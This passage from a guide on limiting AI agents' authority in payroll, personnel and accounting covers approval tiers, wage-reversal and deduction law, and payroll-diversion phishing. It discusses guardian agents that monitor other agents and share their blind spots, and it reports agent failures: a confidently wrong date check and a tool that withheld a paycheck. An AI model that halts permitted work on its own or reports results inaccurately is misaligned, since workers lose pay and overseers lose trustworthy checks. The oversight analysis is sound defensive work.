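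This approach focuses people's attention where mistakes are serious, and it ties each tier to the time left to correct them. But the boundaries between tiers depend on judgment, and they blur even in Paychex's own guide. The guide puts updates to wage garnishments (deductions from wages to pay an employee's debt, often under a court order) in Tier 3 but "handling wage garnishments" in Tier 4. It also describes Tier 2 as work where a person reviews everything, yet its example sends only the exceptions to a specialist. That check is much weaker, because the specialist never sees mistakes that the agent hasn't recognized as exceptions.

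Paychex also suggests that some tasks can move from Tier 3 to Tier 2 after "several consistent pay cycles". For rare tasks, this is weak evidence of reliability. If a company makes 20 retroactive pay changes in that time, an agent that gets one in ten wrong still has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. The number of correct cases would be a better basis for moving a task to Tier 2 than the number of pay cycles.

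Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. According to a case study that IMDA published, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, go to an agent that acts with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to permissions.

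The Dayos result suggests that strict limits on a few dangerous actions can leave most of the work to the agent. But Dayos sells the software, and its case study reports saving $121,000 a year in license fees without giving any error rates. The case study also puts "access requests" in the most automated group and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one. Granting access usually means changing a permission, so the safety of the scheme depends on how Dayos distinguished the two.

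### Holding every payment for approval

Some products avoid having to decide which payments need approval by requiring it for all money movements. Aion Agent, which went on sale on November 2, 2026, prepares payments and chases unpaid invoices for small businesses. According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), someone with approval rights must sign in and approve every payment, submission, signature and message it prepares. Typing "yes" in a chat does not count as approval. The only exception is a standing order, in which the customer allows recurring payments to one payee up to a set amount.

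This rule is easy to understand and to audit. It also covers the actions that are hardest to reverse, and an attacker who takes over an employee's chat account can't use it to release money. For a company that pays 30 bills a month, the extra work is trivial, so this is probably the right rule for a small business to start with.

At a company that pays 3,000, the approver faces a queue of small items, which should be avoided according to the formula. Standing orders help with rent and subscriptions but not with irregular bills. A payment rule also may not protect the records behind the payment. If an agent has copied a false bank account number into a supplier's record, the approver may see a familiar name and a plausible amount and approve the payment. AI AdValorem notes that nobody independent has published error rates for the product.

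Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a general argument against requiring approval for every action. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That is reasonable for programmers, who often watch the agent work and can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but an accountant who steps in a minute after a bank transfer may be too late to reverse it.

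The six cybersecurity agencies are stricter than Aion. They say organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" because security practices, tests and standards for agents are still immature. Taken literally, that limit rules out most payroll and personnel work. Yet the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance also explains how to get human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never handled them. A workable reading is that agents may prepare such actions but not carry them out alone.

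### Approval by a named person

Advice for accountants focuses more on who is responsible. In CPA Australia's magazine, INTHEBLACK, David Lee Kuo Chuen of the Singapore University of Social Sciences says a named human should approve "material, irreversible or external-facing actions", such as regulatory filings, payment releases and large journal entries. Lee also wants each finance agent to have a human sponsor, a financial limit, a list of approved tools and an expiry date, much as a company delegates authority to a manager. IMDA's list of checkpoints is similar but adds unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work.

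A named approver gives auditors someone to question and makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else checked. Having a person approve each irreversible action may also be manageable. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions examined were in software engineering, though, so the share is probably higher in a department that pays people and files returns. Anthropic also relied on its own model to classify the actions.

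The accounting meaning of "material" sets too high a threshold for agents. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the financial statements, which at a large company can mean millions of dollars. An employee's missing wages would never qualify, and a series of small thefts would qualify only after it had gone on for a long time. A company that follows Lee's advice should therefore set lower dollar limits for agents and add a separate rule for decisions about people. Naming an approver also achieves little if that person has no time to look at the evidence.

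Others quoted in the article treat the agent like a new employee. Nick Perrett, who runs a company that builds such systems, would keep whatever reviews already apply to the task. This is a sensible default, but existing reviews were designed for work done at a human pace. Bryan Sng, co-founder of an accounting software company, advises reducing oversight only on evidence of reliability, "not just because three months have passed". His standard is stricter than Paychex's standard of several good pay cycles.

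### AI systems that supervise agents

*Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, from the research firm Gartner, predicts that there will soon be too much AI for people to oversee. It proposes "guardian agents", AI systems that monitor other AI systems. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* gives the example of a purchasing agent that suddenly tries to open the payroll system or starts unusually large transactions. The guardian can raise an alarm, slow the purchasing agent down or block it.

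Automated checks make more economic sense than human review for small transactions. Having a person review the $80 expense claim costs far more than the six cents it saves, but a two-cent automated check would pay for itself if it caught mistakes equally well. Software can also check every transaction before it takes effect, as thoroughly at the end of the day as at the start.

An AI supervisor may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong and the supervisor catches 90% of the mistakes, so ten wrong payments remain. But if half of the mistakes come from forged invoices that both systems accept as genuine, the supervisor catches none of those 50 and 90% of the other 50, so 55 remain. Using a different model for the supervisor helps only partly. The supervisor also needs evidence the agent didn't supply, such as the bank account number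 from an earlier verified payment.

IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) quotes Gartner's own analysts, who warn that supervisory agents without independent safeguards could introduce "new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". They recommend monitoring these agents in real time and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions. Doing so brings back some of the human work the agents were meant to remove.

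The cybersecurity agencies take a middle position, suggesting that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. A company can get much of the benefit of a supervising system with less risk by letting it block or delay changes but never approve one that needs a person's sign-off. The human reviewer may still catch mistakes the system misses, and a payment it wrongly blocks is usually just delayed.

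## Payroll changes and pay runs

A pay run follows the same steps every time, so a company can set an agent's authority separately for each step. Mistakes become much harder to fix once the company has sent the payments to its bank.

### From timesheets to tax returns

A pay run starts when timesheets come in, along with changes such as new hires, raises and leave. An agent can collect these and remind workers whose timesheets are missing. Its most likely mistakes are entering a change twice, giving it the wrong start date or attaching it to the wrong person. A clerk can find most of these mistakes by comparing the approved requests with the changes in the system, which should match one for one.

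The agent shouldn't fill a gap with a guess, such as the previous week's hours, because nobody later in the process could tell the guess from a real timesheet. It also shouldn't hold back anyone's pay. Evil HR Lady's blog post *An AI Tool Withheld an Employee’s Paycheck. That’s Really a Human Error* recounts an anonymous Reddit complaint that an AI payroll tool had flagged a timecard as "irregular" and stopped the deposit. The complaint is unverified, but a flag could easily turn into a missed paycheck if nobody has to review it first.

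Next, the payroll software calculates gross pay, which is pay before deductions. The worker gets $24 for each of the first 40 hours and one and a half times that, $36, for the other six, or $1,176 in total. In *Payroll pulse*, a Thomson Reuters column, Wood distinguishes this kind of automation, which applies fixed formulas, from AI, whose output is probabilistic. The agent should therefore leave the arithmetic to the payroll software, but it can still cause errors by entering the wrong data. If it records all 46 hours as ordinary time, the software calculates $1,104, which is $72 too little. The worker may notice the shortfall on payday, but a report listing everyone with more than 40 hours and no overtime would find it sooner.

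An agent can read a new court order, such as one for child support, and draft the payroll deduction, but it could easily make a mistake because the rules differ by type of debt. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Deduction Problems under the Texas Payday Law* points to separate legal limits for child support, tax levies and student loans. Texas also lets an employer charge the employee up to $10 a month for handling a child support order, but only $5 for spousal maintenance. Few people can tell at a glance whether their take-home pay is right, so the first sign of a mistake may be a letter from the court. A clerk can find the mistake earlier by checking each new deduction against the order itself, not the agent's summary.

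Before releasing any money, staff check the control totals. A control total is a sum taken at two points, such as the total hours on the timesheets and in the payroll system, to show that nothing was lost or added in between. Staff also compare the pay run with the previous one and investigate any change above a set size.

Agents can probably help most at this step. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026) describes an agent that detects a problem in a pay run, explains the cause in under a minute and proposes a fix for a person to approve. In the example, three workers transferred to other companies and left seven unsettled balances totaling $5,091.70. The agent drafts 14 entries, one to cancel each balance in the old company and one to recreate it in the new one. The brochure then gives the total as $5,091.80. The ten-cent difference is presumably a slip, but control totals are meant to catch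 such errors.

An agent may explain away a real error. If it reports that overtime costs rose because of the holiday season, a busy reviewer may not ask whether the season accounts for the whole increase. Tiana Neal, a payroll consultant whom Wood interviewed, recommends tracing the data from input to output and checking the system's settings, the data and the users' actions separately. Often the software has worked as someone configured it.

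The company then releases the bank file, a list of account numbers and amounts for its bank to pay. An agent might send an old version of the file, or send the right one twice because it received no confirmation. The bank may stop a duplicate. Otherwise, the company will find out about the error from its bank balance or from employees.

Tax filings come last, and an agent can fill in the return and compare it with the pay runs it covers. A typical mistake would be to leave out a correction that staff made after payday, so that the return doesn't match the payroll records. The company can file an amended return, but it may not know it needs to until the tax authority writes months later.

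### Why the bank file is the dividing line

Wood says payroll becomes irreversible when the company finalizes the figures and releases the file to the ACH (Automated Clearing House) network, which carries direct deposits in the United States. That is slightly too strong, since a company can reverse a deposit, though only in narrow conditions.

Nacha, the organization that writes the network's rules, sets them out in Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*. The reversal has to reach the employee's bank within five banking days after the original payment settles. The company may reverse a wage payment only if:

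- it duplicated an earlier payment
- it went to the wrong person
- the amount was wrong
- it went out later than intended
- it was one of certain payments to a departing employee.

Grasshopper Bank's *ACH Reversals* explains that the last reason applies when the employee has already received the same money by check. Failing to fund the payroll is not a valid reason for a reversal. If a company reverses a payment for a reason that isn't on the list, the employee's bank can send the reversal back, and the employee has about 60 days to dispute it.

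A reversal must also be for the same amount as the original payment. If an employee was owed $1,000 and got $1,100, the company can't reverse only the extra $100. It has to reverse the whole $1,100 and then pay $1,000, and the employee may have rent due before the new payment arrives.

According to Macha, a payments association, a company that needs to reverse a whole file must do so within 24 hours of discovering the error and still within the five days. It must also send a corrected file unless the problem was a duplicate. The 24-hour limit doesn't apply to reversing a single payment, but the company must notify the employee.

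Even a correct reversal may recover nothing. Peoples Bank (2024) tells its business customers that reversals are only requests, and that the receiving bank doesn't have to overdraw the employee's account to honor one. If the employee has already spent the money, the company has to recover it some other way.

These rules make a check before release much more valuable than one afterwards. If staff wait until two weeks after payday to compare the run with last month's, they are too late to reverse anything. Releasing a file takes a person a few minutes once or twice a month, so a company saves almost nothing by handing that step to an agent. The person who releases the file should not have prepared the run and should see totals taken directly from the payroll system.

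### Recovering overpaid wages

A company that can't reverse an overpayment can ask the employee for the money or deduct it from later wages. The Texas Workforce Commission, citing two Department of Labor rulings, explains that US federal law treats an overpayment like a loan or wage advance, so the employer may deduct it even if that takes a paycheck below the minimum wage.

State law is often stricter. Texas requires the employee's written authorization to deduct an overpayment from wages. Michigan doesn't if the employer meets certain conditions, but the Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs' *Overpayment Deductions* rules out any such deduction that would take pay below the minimum wage.

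New York lets an employer deduct an overpayment from wages only if it was due to "a mathematical or other clerical error". The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 193*, requires the employer to first notify the employee and offer a way to dispute the amount. This provision expires on November 6, 2028. Littler, an employment law firm, adds that the employer may deduct only overpayments made in the eight weeks before its notice.

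Under New York's wording, a mistyped number is plainly a clerical error. If an agent misreads a union contract and overpays everyone it covers, the mistake looks more like a wrong interpretation, and the company would need a lawyer to say whether it could deduct the money. Because of the eight-week limit, an employer that takes six months to notice a monthly overpayment can deduct only about the last two months of it.

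The rule in Great Britain is simpler. Section 14 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, *Excepted deductions* (2020), lifts the usual restrictions on deductions when an employer recovers an overpayment made "for any reason". This would cover an agent's misreading as well as a typing error. *Deductions from pay and wages*, guidance from Britain's workplace advice service, Acas, confirms that such a deduction may take pay below the minimum wage. It also tells employers to notify workers as soon as possible before making a deduction they don't expect.

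When an employee has been overpaid, an agent can calculate the overpayment, find the rules for the employee's state and draft the notice. A person should decide how quickly to take the money back, because someone who spent an extra $600 in good faith may need several months to repay it.

### Changing an employee's bank account

Changing the account that receives someone's wages takes a minute, and a false request can send an entire salary to a thief. In October 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-2657 had done this at American universities. The group sent emails about campus illnesses, misconduct reports or employee benefits, with links to fake login pages. Some employees entered their passwords and one-time login codes there, while others had no second login step. Microsoft counted 11 compromised accounts at three universities since March 2025. The group used them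 to send more phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Microsoft gives no total for the stolen wages.

Once the thieves had an employee's login, they set up a rule in the employee's mailbox that deleted messages from Workday, which held the payroll details. They then replaced the bank account number in the employee's Workday profile with their own, and the mailbox rule deleted Workday's usual warning about the change. The thieves also registered their own phone numbers to receive the employee's login codes, so they could log in again later. They used stolen logins and didn't need a flaw in Workday.

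Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*, published in April 2026, describes a later campaign in Canada in which another group relied partly on personnel staff. The group put a fake Microsoft login page at the top of search results for phrases such as "Office 365". It then emailed personnel staff from employees' real accounts, with the subject line "Question about direct deposit", and used a mailbox rule to hide the replies. In the one case where Microsoft confirmed a loss, staff replied with instructions for changing the deposit account, and the thief followed them.

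In both campaigns, an email asking the employee to confirm the change would have reached a mailbox that the thief controlled. The company should therefore confirm the change through a channel that the employee's login doesn't open. A payroll clerk can speak to the employee in person or call a phone number that the company had on file well before the request, since a thief who can edit the bank details may be able to edit the phone number too. A message in the company's chat app is no safer than email if the same login opens both.

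An agent can't replace this call by reading the request more carefully. The Canadian requests came from the right email addresses and used ordinary language. The agent can queue each request for the clerk and point out warning signs, such as a recently changed phone number or two employees asking for the same account. The clerk makes the call and enters the new account number. If the employee doesn't answer before the deadline, the company can pay into the old account for one more run or, if that account may be closed, hand the employee a check.

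A company might not recover a diverted salary. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the company's bank has been able since October 2024 to ask the receiving bank to return a payment for any reason. The receiving bank must reply within ten banking days but may refuse. If the receiving bank itself suspects fraud, it can return the money without being asked, but normally only until the second banking day after the payment settles.

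Two newer rules should help somewhat. Since March 20, 2026, companies have had to label wage payments "PAYROLL". According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the label is meant to let receiving banks notice new or multiple wage payments going to one account, although banks don't have to act on this. Since June 2026, every business that sends payments through the network has also needed procedures for identifying fraud. The same document's guidance on that rule suggests controls on changes to payroll payment details but doesn't require companies to look for fraud before a payment goes out, so a company could follow the rule and still pay the thief.

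### One wrong overtime rule, 5,000 employees

Suppose a company pays 5,000 warehouse workers once a month. Each works 160 ordinary hours at $24, and last month each also worked 10 hours of overtime at $36. Each earned $4,200, for a total of $21 million. This month, an agent updates the pay rules for a new contract and mistakenly sets the overtime rate to $24.

If everybody works 10 hours of overtime again, each person loses $120 and the total falls by $600,000, or 2.9%. A company that investigates any change above 2% would find the mistake before releasing the file, but one with a 5% threshold would miss it.

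Overtime varies from month to month, though. Suppose this month is busier and everyone works 15 hours of overtime:

| Check | Last month | This month | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime hours on timesheets and in the payroll system | 50,000 in both | 75,000 in both | No |
| Take-home pay in the payroll system and in the bank file | Equal | Equal | No |
| Total gross pay | $21 million | $21 million | No |
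| Overtime pay divided by overtime hours | $36 | $24 | Yes |

The company owes its workers $21.9 million and is about to underpay them by $900,000, but the pay run's total matches last month's to the dollar. Control totals don't catch the error because they only show whether figures were transferred intact, and these were. Comparing the total with last month's doesn't catch it either, because the extra hours exactly offset the lower rate. An exact match would be a coincidence, but a rough one is enough to keep the difference under the threshold. Next month the comparison will be even weaker, because both months will include the wrong rate.

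Software can catch the error by dividing overtime pay by overtime hours for each group of workers and flagging any change in the rate. A clerk can also catch it by calculating one payslip by hand from the contract, and any worker with overtime will do because the rule is wrong for everyone. A parallel run, which calculates the same month under the old and new setups, would also show the difference. A company should require at least one of these checks whenever a person or an agent changes a pay rule.

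If all the checks failed, the underpaid workers would probably complain, and the company could pay them the difference. The company would be worse off if the agent had set the rate at $48, because it would have overpaid by $900,000 and very few people might report it. To recover the money, it would have to reverse 5,000 entire paychecks within five banking days or follow each state's rules on deductions. Canada's Phoenix payroll system left the government with a similar problem on a much larger scale.

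### Payroll actions by level of authority

| Level | Payroll action | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Flagging missing hours | A reminder changes nobody's pay, as long as the agent can't fill in the hours or stop a payment |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Entering a raise or timesheet correction that a manager has approved | A clerk checks the entry before the pay run |
| Proposes for approval | Retroactive pay | It affects periods for which the company may already have filed tax returns |
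| Proposes for approval | Court-ordered deductions | A clerk has to compare the figures with the order |
| Proposes for approval | Final pay | The permitted deductions depend on the state and the type of job |
| Proposes for approval | Changing a pay rule | One mistake affects everyone the rule covers |
| May not act | Executive pay | There are few cases, often with individually negotiated terms, so an agent saves little time |
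| May not act | Changing bank details | Someone has to confirm the request with the employee |
| May not act | Releasing the bank file | The company may be unable to get the money back |

Final pay shows why an informed person needs to review the agent's draft. Suppose a departing employee has taken more paid leave than they had earned. SHRM, an American association for personnel professionals, says federal law lets the employer deduct the difference from the last paycheck of an employee eligible for overtime, if the employer explained this before granting the leave. SHRM advises against doing this for employees exempt from overtime rules, and state law may forbid it for either group.

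Payroll vendors would classify some of these actions differently. Paychex is stricter about final pay after a dismissal, which it leaves to a person. A cautious company could reasonably do the same, because dismissals often end in disputes. For retroactive pay, Paychex allows more automation and might eventually let staff review the changes after they are made.

Workday promises human oversight at every step. Taken literally, that is stricter than this list, since nobody needs to approve a timesheet reminder, but in practice it may be looser. In the example of the three transferred workers, the user can select and submit the whole batch, and sharing it for review is a separate button. A second person's check therefore seems optional, even for entries that move money owed from one company's books to another's.

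The widest disagreement is with vendors that promote "touchless payroll", a term that suggests nobody needs to approve the run. Anita Lettink, who advises employers and vendors on payroll technology, told Wood that payroll staff still have to correct errors and sign off on each run. According to Wood's column, managers of large payrolls generally take "touchless" to mean less rework once they have designed and tested their controls. In that sense of the term, a person would still have to release the file.

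## Personnel records and decisions about employees

Most changes to personnel records don't move money, so a company may want to give an agent more freedom with them than with payroll. Many are clerical, such as recording that an employee has moved, finished a safety course or taken two days of leave. Others are decisions about the employee, such as a change of grade, a disciplinary note, a dismissal or a change in eligibility for health insurance. The personnel system stores both kinds as fields that anyone with the right access can edit, and a clerical edit can trigger a decision about an employee without anyone choosing to make it.

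### How one status change spreads

Suppose a manager emails the personnel department that Dana Ruiz's last day is Friday. Ruiz is about to start three months of medical leave. An agent that handles the mailbox opens her record, where the status field offers "active", "on leave" and "terminated". It picks "terminated" and enters Friday's date. Other systems read that field every night and act on it:

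| System | What the new status starts | What remains after a clerk corrects the status two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Stops her salary and pays out her unused vacation | The company owes her salary, and her vacation balance is zero |
| Health insurance | Notifies the insurer to end her coverage | The insurer has to reinstate her and may already have refused a claim |
| Building access | Cancels her badge | She needs a new badge |

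The change also closes her computer accounts. Every system worked as its administrators had configured it. Ruiz won't notice that her badge has stopped working while she is at home, and she could first learn of the problem from a hospital bill.

A personnel clerk might have known about the leave or asked the manager. An agent might ask too, but the company shouldn't depend on that. It can require a resignation letter or a signed dismissal before anyone sets the status to "terminated", and hold the insurance and badge changes until a clerk approves them. The approval screen should list the effects, because a clerk may approve "status: terminated" out of habit but is more likely to question "health insurance ends June 30".

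Other fields affect smaller decisions. A new address in another state can change the tax that payroll withholds. An expired forklift certificate can take a driver off next week's shifts, and a wrong leave balance can lead a manager to refuse a vacation. Even a phone number matters if payroll staff call it to confirm new bank details. A company therefore has to find out which people and systems act on each field, rather than sort fields by name, and treat a change as a decision if it affects what an employee receives or may do.

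### How often agents get personnel requests right

The conference paper *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 requests covering seven departments at a fictional company with 75 employees. An agent passed only if its answer was right and the company's database ended up in the right state.

On average, agents passed 80.7% of the personnel requests, compared with 51.6% for project work, the weakest area. Nearly one in five personnel requests would therefore fail. Some of those failures would be incomplete answers, which do less damage than a wrong record.

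The researchers also examined the best-ranked system's failures across all seven departments. When the database ended up wrong, 60% of the causes were writing to the wrong record or entering the wrong value, and another 28% were changes the system never made. The system typically went wrong while looking something up, for instance by choosing the wrong one of two similarly named records.

In one failure, the agent had to check the contract end dates of three employees connected with a fraud investigation and open a ticket naming anyone whose contract expired before December 31, 2025. It found the right dates but treated October 29 as later than December 31, so it left out the employee whose contract ended on October 29. The answer was fluent and confident, and a reviewer who read only that would have had no reason to doubt it. Comparing the dates would have revealed the error in seconds.

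These results come from one fictional company and requests written in Chinese. The ten models that the researchers compared most fully were all Chinese, so the strongest American models might do better. But each request stayed within one department, while Ruiz's status change affected payroll, an insurer and the building's doors, so it is harder to check than anything in the test. Even within one department, the median pass rate fell from 83.8% for the simplest requests to 56.6% for the most complex.

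### What the law reserves for people

European and Californian rules on automated decisions cover hiring, promotion and dismissal to varying degrees, but none requires a person to approve a new address or a training record.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects | Applies |
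| EU AI Act, employment category | Systems for recruitment, promotion, termination, monitoring performance, and assigning tasks by behavior or personal traits | Main duties start on December 2, 2027 |
| California's anti-discrimination rules | Systems that make, or help people make, decisions about employment benefits | Apply since October 1, 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Decisions on hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and termination made without human involvement | Employers must comply by January 1, 2027 |
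| California's SB 947 | Discipline and termination | Signed; probably takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or they have explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

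The leading ruling on what counts as an automated decision came from the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to employers. If an agent proposes performance grades and managers accept nearly all of them, a court might treat the proposal as the decision.

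California's privacy regulator, by contrast, narrowed its rules. The draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the final version covers only technology that replaces one. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that this makes the rules simpler for businesses to implement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves 200 grades in ten minutes would have trouble meeting the review requirement.

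An employer that can't meet these conditions must assess the privacy risks and notify people before using the technology. The rules generally apply to businesses with more than $26.6 million in annual revenue or large volumes of personal data, according to *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, by Argento, Gordon and Ray. The lawyers expect meaningful review to be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants but feasible when a manager evaluates individual employees.

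Human review doesn't exempt an employer from California's other two sets of rules. Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* points out that the anti-discrimination rules also cover systems that "facilitate human decision-making". Employers must also keep the data from these systems for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025).

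California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as peer reviews or the personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The employer must also give the employee written notice that describes the data used and names a person who can explain the decision. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 30, 2026. Most California laws take effect the following January 1 unless they set their own date.

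The corroboration rule has a weakness if an agent also maintains the personnel file. Suppose it wrongly records five absences and later recommends a warning for poor attendance. A reviewer who opens the file will find five absences and confirm the recommendation, even though the agent wrote both. The reviewer needs evidence that didn't come from the agent, such as door logs or the employee's own account.

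The EU's AI Act will also require employers to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems and to inform workers before using such systems. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the date to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the fields affected. The postponement doesn't change Article 22 of the GDPR.

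Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. An agent that files training certificates would probably be exempt, but one that uses them to rank employees for promotion would not.

It is unclear whether these laws cover Ruiz's case, because nobody evaluated her or chose to dismiss her. Her lawyer could argue that the agent made an automated decision with serious effects, while the company would call the status change a data entry error. Complying with these laws therefore won't be enough to protect employees from mistaken status changes.

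### What *Mobley v. Workday* has and hasn't settled

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched American lawsuit in this area, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The case concerns hiring, not the records of existing employees, and the federal court in Northern California has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

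In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider groups that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions" and that employers choose which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of the people who joined. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

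An employer that uses an agent in personnel decisions needs a record for each person showing what the agent produced, who saw it and what they decided, in case someone who is rejected or dismissed asks whether AI played a part. A list of the features the company had switched on would not show whether AI played a part in that person's case. The employer also should not assume that its vendor will bear the liability, since Workday's defense is that the employers made the decisions.

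### What an agent that can read every file might reveal

An agent can harm an employee without changing a record. Suppose a manager asks why Omar has missed so many Mondays. If the agent has the personnel department's access, it may open his medical file, which the manager couldn't have opened, and answer that he is having dialysis. The company can't undo that disclosure. The agent should therefore look up records with the access rights of the person asking, much as HUD's inspector general recommended for attended bots.

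An agent can also carry information from one task to another. Suppose it helps Omar with an insurance claim in the morning and drafts his performance review in the afternoon. If the agent still has the claim in its working text or saved notes, the draft may mention "health-related attendance problems". Even if the manager deletes the phrase, Omar could reasonably suspect that his illness affected his rating.

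The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep medical information about employees in separate, confidential files, and the GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. An agent with access to all of a company's records can undermine both protections by using information from one task in another, even if every file stays in its proper place. To prevent this, the company can start each task in a fresh session and give the agent only the fields it needs. For a performance review, for example, the agent needs the year's goals and results but not the reasons for an employee's sick leave.

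Liu and colleagues' results suggest how accidental disclosures could happen, although the study didn't measure privacy. Among the causes of wrong answers from the best-ranked system, 25% were wrong values or the wrong person or item, and 24% were extra items nobody asked for. An extra item from a personnel file may be a colleague's disciplinary record, which is more serious than an extra entry in a supplier list.

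In the test's fraud investigation, the request specified a ticket title that described the employees as involved in a compliance investigation. At a real company, an agent that followed this instruction would reveal the investigation to everyone who could see the ticket queue. A cautious agent would suggest a neutral title and put the reason in a restricted field.

Auditors need to know what the agent read, but a log that copies every page becomes a second personnel file. For sensitive fields, the company can log which field the agent opened and when, without copying the contents.

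### The case for more automation

Delays harm employees too. A new employee whose insurance form waits two weeks in a queue may postpone seeing a doctor. Clerks can also apply the same leave policy differently, giving one parent a week more than another. If an agent handles a medical leave request, perhaps only one person needs to read the diagnosis instead of three.

Heavy rules for simple tools would lose some of these benefits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of California's SB 947 in 2025, partly because it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 947 as narrower, but a broad group of industry associations still opposed it.

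Speed is a convincing reason to use agents for clerical changes, where they save the most time and a clerk can check the result later. It is a weaker reason to use them for dismissals, since few companies dismiss enough people for the time saved to matter much.

Consistency is less certain. In the fraud investigation test, the same model compared the dates correctly when it ran in different agent software. Even a consistent agent can be unfair. If the attendance policy counts medical appointments as ordinary absences, the agent will mark down every employee with a chronic illness, whereas a manager might have noticed the problem in the first case.

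The privacy argument holds only if the company lets fewer people see the information. An agent that reads every file and answers any manager's questions could expose the diagnosis to more people than the three who used to handle the form.

### Personnel actions by level of authority

An employee who objects to a decision needs to reach someone who can change it. Under California's privacy rules, employees can generally opt out of automated decisions on promotion, demotion, suspension or termination unless the employer offers an appeal to a human reviewer. Argento and colleagues explain that the reviewer must consider the employee's information and have authority over the decision. SB 947 requires a contact who can explain the decision, but that person may not be able to reverse it. A company should apply the stricter standard in both cases, and the person who hears the objection shouldn't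 be the one who approved the decision.

SB 947 would allow an agent to recommend a dismissal if a person corroborates it. Having the agent only gather the facts is safer, because under the SCHUFA reasoning a recommendation that managers routinely follow might count as the decision.

| Level | Personnel action | Reason or condition | Who hears an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Reminding someone that a certificate will expire | The reminder changes no record | A personnel clerk |
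| Acts alone | Telling employees their own leave balance | The agent can open only that employee's record | A personnel clerk |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Entering a new address in the same state | A clerk checks it before the next pay run | A second personnel clerk |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | Recording approved leave or a completed course | A clerk compares it with the approval or certificate before anyone relies on it | A second personnel clerk |
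| Proposes for approval | Changing employment status | A clerk checks the signed decision and sees every effect on pay, insurance and access | A personnel manager who can get all the effects reversed |
| Proposes for approval | Starting or ending a benefit | A benefits specialist checks the plan's rules | A second benefits specialist |
| Proposes for approval | Filing a disciplinary note that a manager wrote | A clerk confirms that it is going into the right person's file | A manager senior to the author |
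| May not act | Choosing or recommending a grade, a disciplinary measure or a dismissal | A manager has to weigh the facts and answer for the decision | A senior manager who took no part in it |
| May not act | Opening medical or disciplinary files for an unrelated task | The company can't undo a disclosure | The privacy officer |
| May not act | Rejecting an employee's objection | The agent would be judging its own work | A senior personnel manager |

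## Ledger entries, supplier payments and the month-end close

An accountant can usually correct a wrong ledger entry before it hurts anyone, so a company may be more willing to let an agent work on the ledger than on wages or personnel files. Software can also check part of the work, because debits and credits must balance. But a false entry can also balance, and tests suggest that agents still can't reliably close a month's accounts without an accountant.

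### How a company closes a month

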